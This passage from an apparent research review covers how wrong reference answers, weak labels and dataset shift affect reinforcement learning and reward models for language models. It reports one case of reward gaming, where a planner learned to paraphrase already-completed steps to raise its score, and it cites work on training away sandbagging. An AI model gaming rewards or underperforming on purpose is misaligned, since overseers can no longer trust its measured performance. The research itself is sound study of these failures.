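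They removed those answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Accuracy was 9.0% lower than with correct references on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two other groups of tests. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5% when a tenth of them were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

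The model trained on wrong references still slightly outperformed the original model when each had one attempt per problem. With several attempts, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the original. Training had made it more consistent but had removed some correct solutions from the range it produced.

Zhu and Kang then tried five newer algorithms on data in which half the references were wrong. None consistently outperformed GRPO on the same data, and all stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO on clean data. One of the five was the forward correction, which they supplied with the true error rates.

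To study errors made by people, they used BIRD, the set of database questions that Ye and colleagues also used. They checked 600 of its training examples and found and corrected mistakes in 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not reliably help here either.

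The way each study produced its errors explains much of the disagreement.

| Study | How the errors arose | Could a wrong answer earn more on average than a correct one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random errors in each verdict, at set rates | Only when $J$ is below zero |
| Cai and colleagues, simulated errors | Random errors, in one test more frequent for awkward formats | No |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | The model's own wrong answers used as references | Yes, on every mislabelled problem |
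| Zhu and Kang, BIRD | Mistakes by human annotators | Yes, if the model makes the same mistake |

Random and systematic errors can produce the same overall error rates. Suppose a model solves each problem correctly in 40% of attempts, gives one particular wrong answer in 30%, and gives various other wrong answers in the rest. In one dataset, the program errs at random, accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of correct ones. In another, the program compares answers correctly, but a fifth of the reference answers are wrong and match the model's most common error. The second dataset has the same overall rates of false positives and false negatives as the first.

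| Dataset | Correct answer's average reward | Common wrong answer's average reward | Other wrong answers' average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, all problems | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong references, the correctly labelled four-fifths | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong references, the mislabelled fifth | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The correct answer has the advantage on every problem when errors are random, but when references are wrong, the common error has the advantage on a fifth of the problems. $J$ is −0.5 on those problems, although it is 0.7 overall. Neither correction can fix this, because both still favour accepted answers over rejected ones. rDPO had the same limitation when labellers preferred long answers.

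The problem is especially bad when the references are the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang found that the model received 149% more reward during training with these references than with correct ones, because it already often gave those wrong answers. Its outputs also became less varied, which left it fewer chances to find the correct solution.

In their experiments, training with random references left the model 6.7% to 27.8% below its original accuracy, which is harder to explain. A random number between 1 and 1,000 will rarely match anything the model writes, so one would expect such references to waste training but do little damage. One possible cause, which nobody has tested, is GRPO's rescaling. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match, it receives an advantage of 3.9, the largest possible in a group of that size, whatever the quality of its reasoning.

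"Destructive" is a fair description when most references are wrong, as in the BIRD sample, but a 1.5% loss when a tenth are wrong is modest. All five algorithms kept the wrong references and changed only how the model learned from them. Online Label Refinement, by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, replaces suspect references, and it helped even when the errors were the model's own wrong answers. Results from this method and from the corrected BIRD data suggest that correcting references works better than adjusting the updates.

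### Reward models on unfamiliar comparisons

Where no program can check the answers, reinforcement learning still needs a learned reward model, which must remain reliable as the answers change. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models trained on a weak model's labels work on other preference datasets. They trained a small model on half of a dataset's human comparisons, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models of 1.7 and 8 billion.

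On new comparisons from the same dataset, the large reward models were on average only 1.0 point less accurate than the ceiling set by training on human labels. In the Llama experiments, they recovered 32% to 146% of the gap between the small model and the ceiling, far more than the roughly 10% that Burns and colleagues usually found for reward models. But these gaps were only about two to five points, so small differences in accuracy change that percentage a lot.

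On the other datasets, the average shortfall grew to 6.4 points. Only about 1.2 points of this came from the weak labels. The rest remained when Le and colleagues trained on human labels instead, so the change of dataset was a bigger problem than weak supervision. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to labellers, so some of the shortfall may reflect different standards of quality rather than a failure to recognise it.

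Keeping the reward model's internal representations close to those of the model it started from helped in many cases. For a Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer3, this method increased the lead over the small supervisor on another dataset from 1.5 to 8.2 points. But with the same training and test datasets, a Qwen reward model trained this way scored 2.6 points below its supervisor.

The researchers tested the reward models on existing answers and used them to choose the best of four, but did not use them for reinforcement learning. Testing on other datasets is also less demanding than optimisation, because nobody wrote the answers in those datasets to score highly on the reward model being tested.

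### Weak demonstrations and reinforcement learning together

*RECIPE* (Seminara, Furnari and Torresani, 2026) reports a case where weak labels harmed reinforcement learning much less than they harmed SFT. The models receive part of an instructional video, or a text summary of it, and must write the remaining steps. The good labels were steps written by people, and the weak ones were steps extracted from the video by a small vision-language model.

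SFT trained the model to reproduce the labelled steps. For reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded plans that matched the narration of similar videos from a collection of 1.2 million. A language model then scored the results on six criteria, including the order of the steps and their agreement with a human-written plan. On datasets not used in training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 23.1% before finetuning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 39.4% with the human labels and 36.0% with the weak ones, while SFT on the weak labels lowered it to 13.7%.

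The weak labels supplied the steps completed so far, which formed part of the prompt and a baseline for the reward, but the model was never trained to reproduce them. The reward came mainly from the narrations, so replacing human labels with weak ones left most of it unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong rewards. SFT had no comparable training signal independent of the labels. It also did poorly when all the labels came from people, so label errors cannot fully explain its poor performance. Seminara and colleagues attribute that result to training on clean histories and testing on noisy ones.

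A plan could score well by repeating steps that had already happened, because those steps also matched the narration. The researchers therefore rewarded a plan only for how much it improved on the score of the completed steps. Without that baseline, the model learned to paraphrase the completed steps, which lowered its score on new datasets from 39.4% to 30.8%.

They also found that reinforcement learning alone did at least as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning at all three model sizes. In other studies, using both stages helped. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning worked, while neither worked reliably alone. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Llama 3.2 3B needed demonstrations with explicit reasoning before it could learn much from weak rewards.

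The starting model may explain the difference. The Qwen models could often write a reasonable plan from the start, except for the smallest, which scored under 2%. Where useful behaviour is rare or missing, even flawed demonstrations can make it common enough for the judge to reward.
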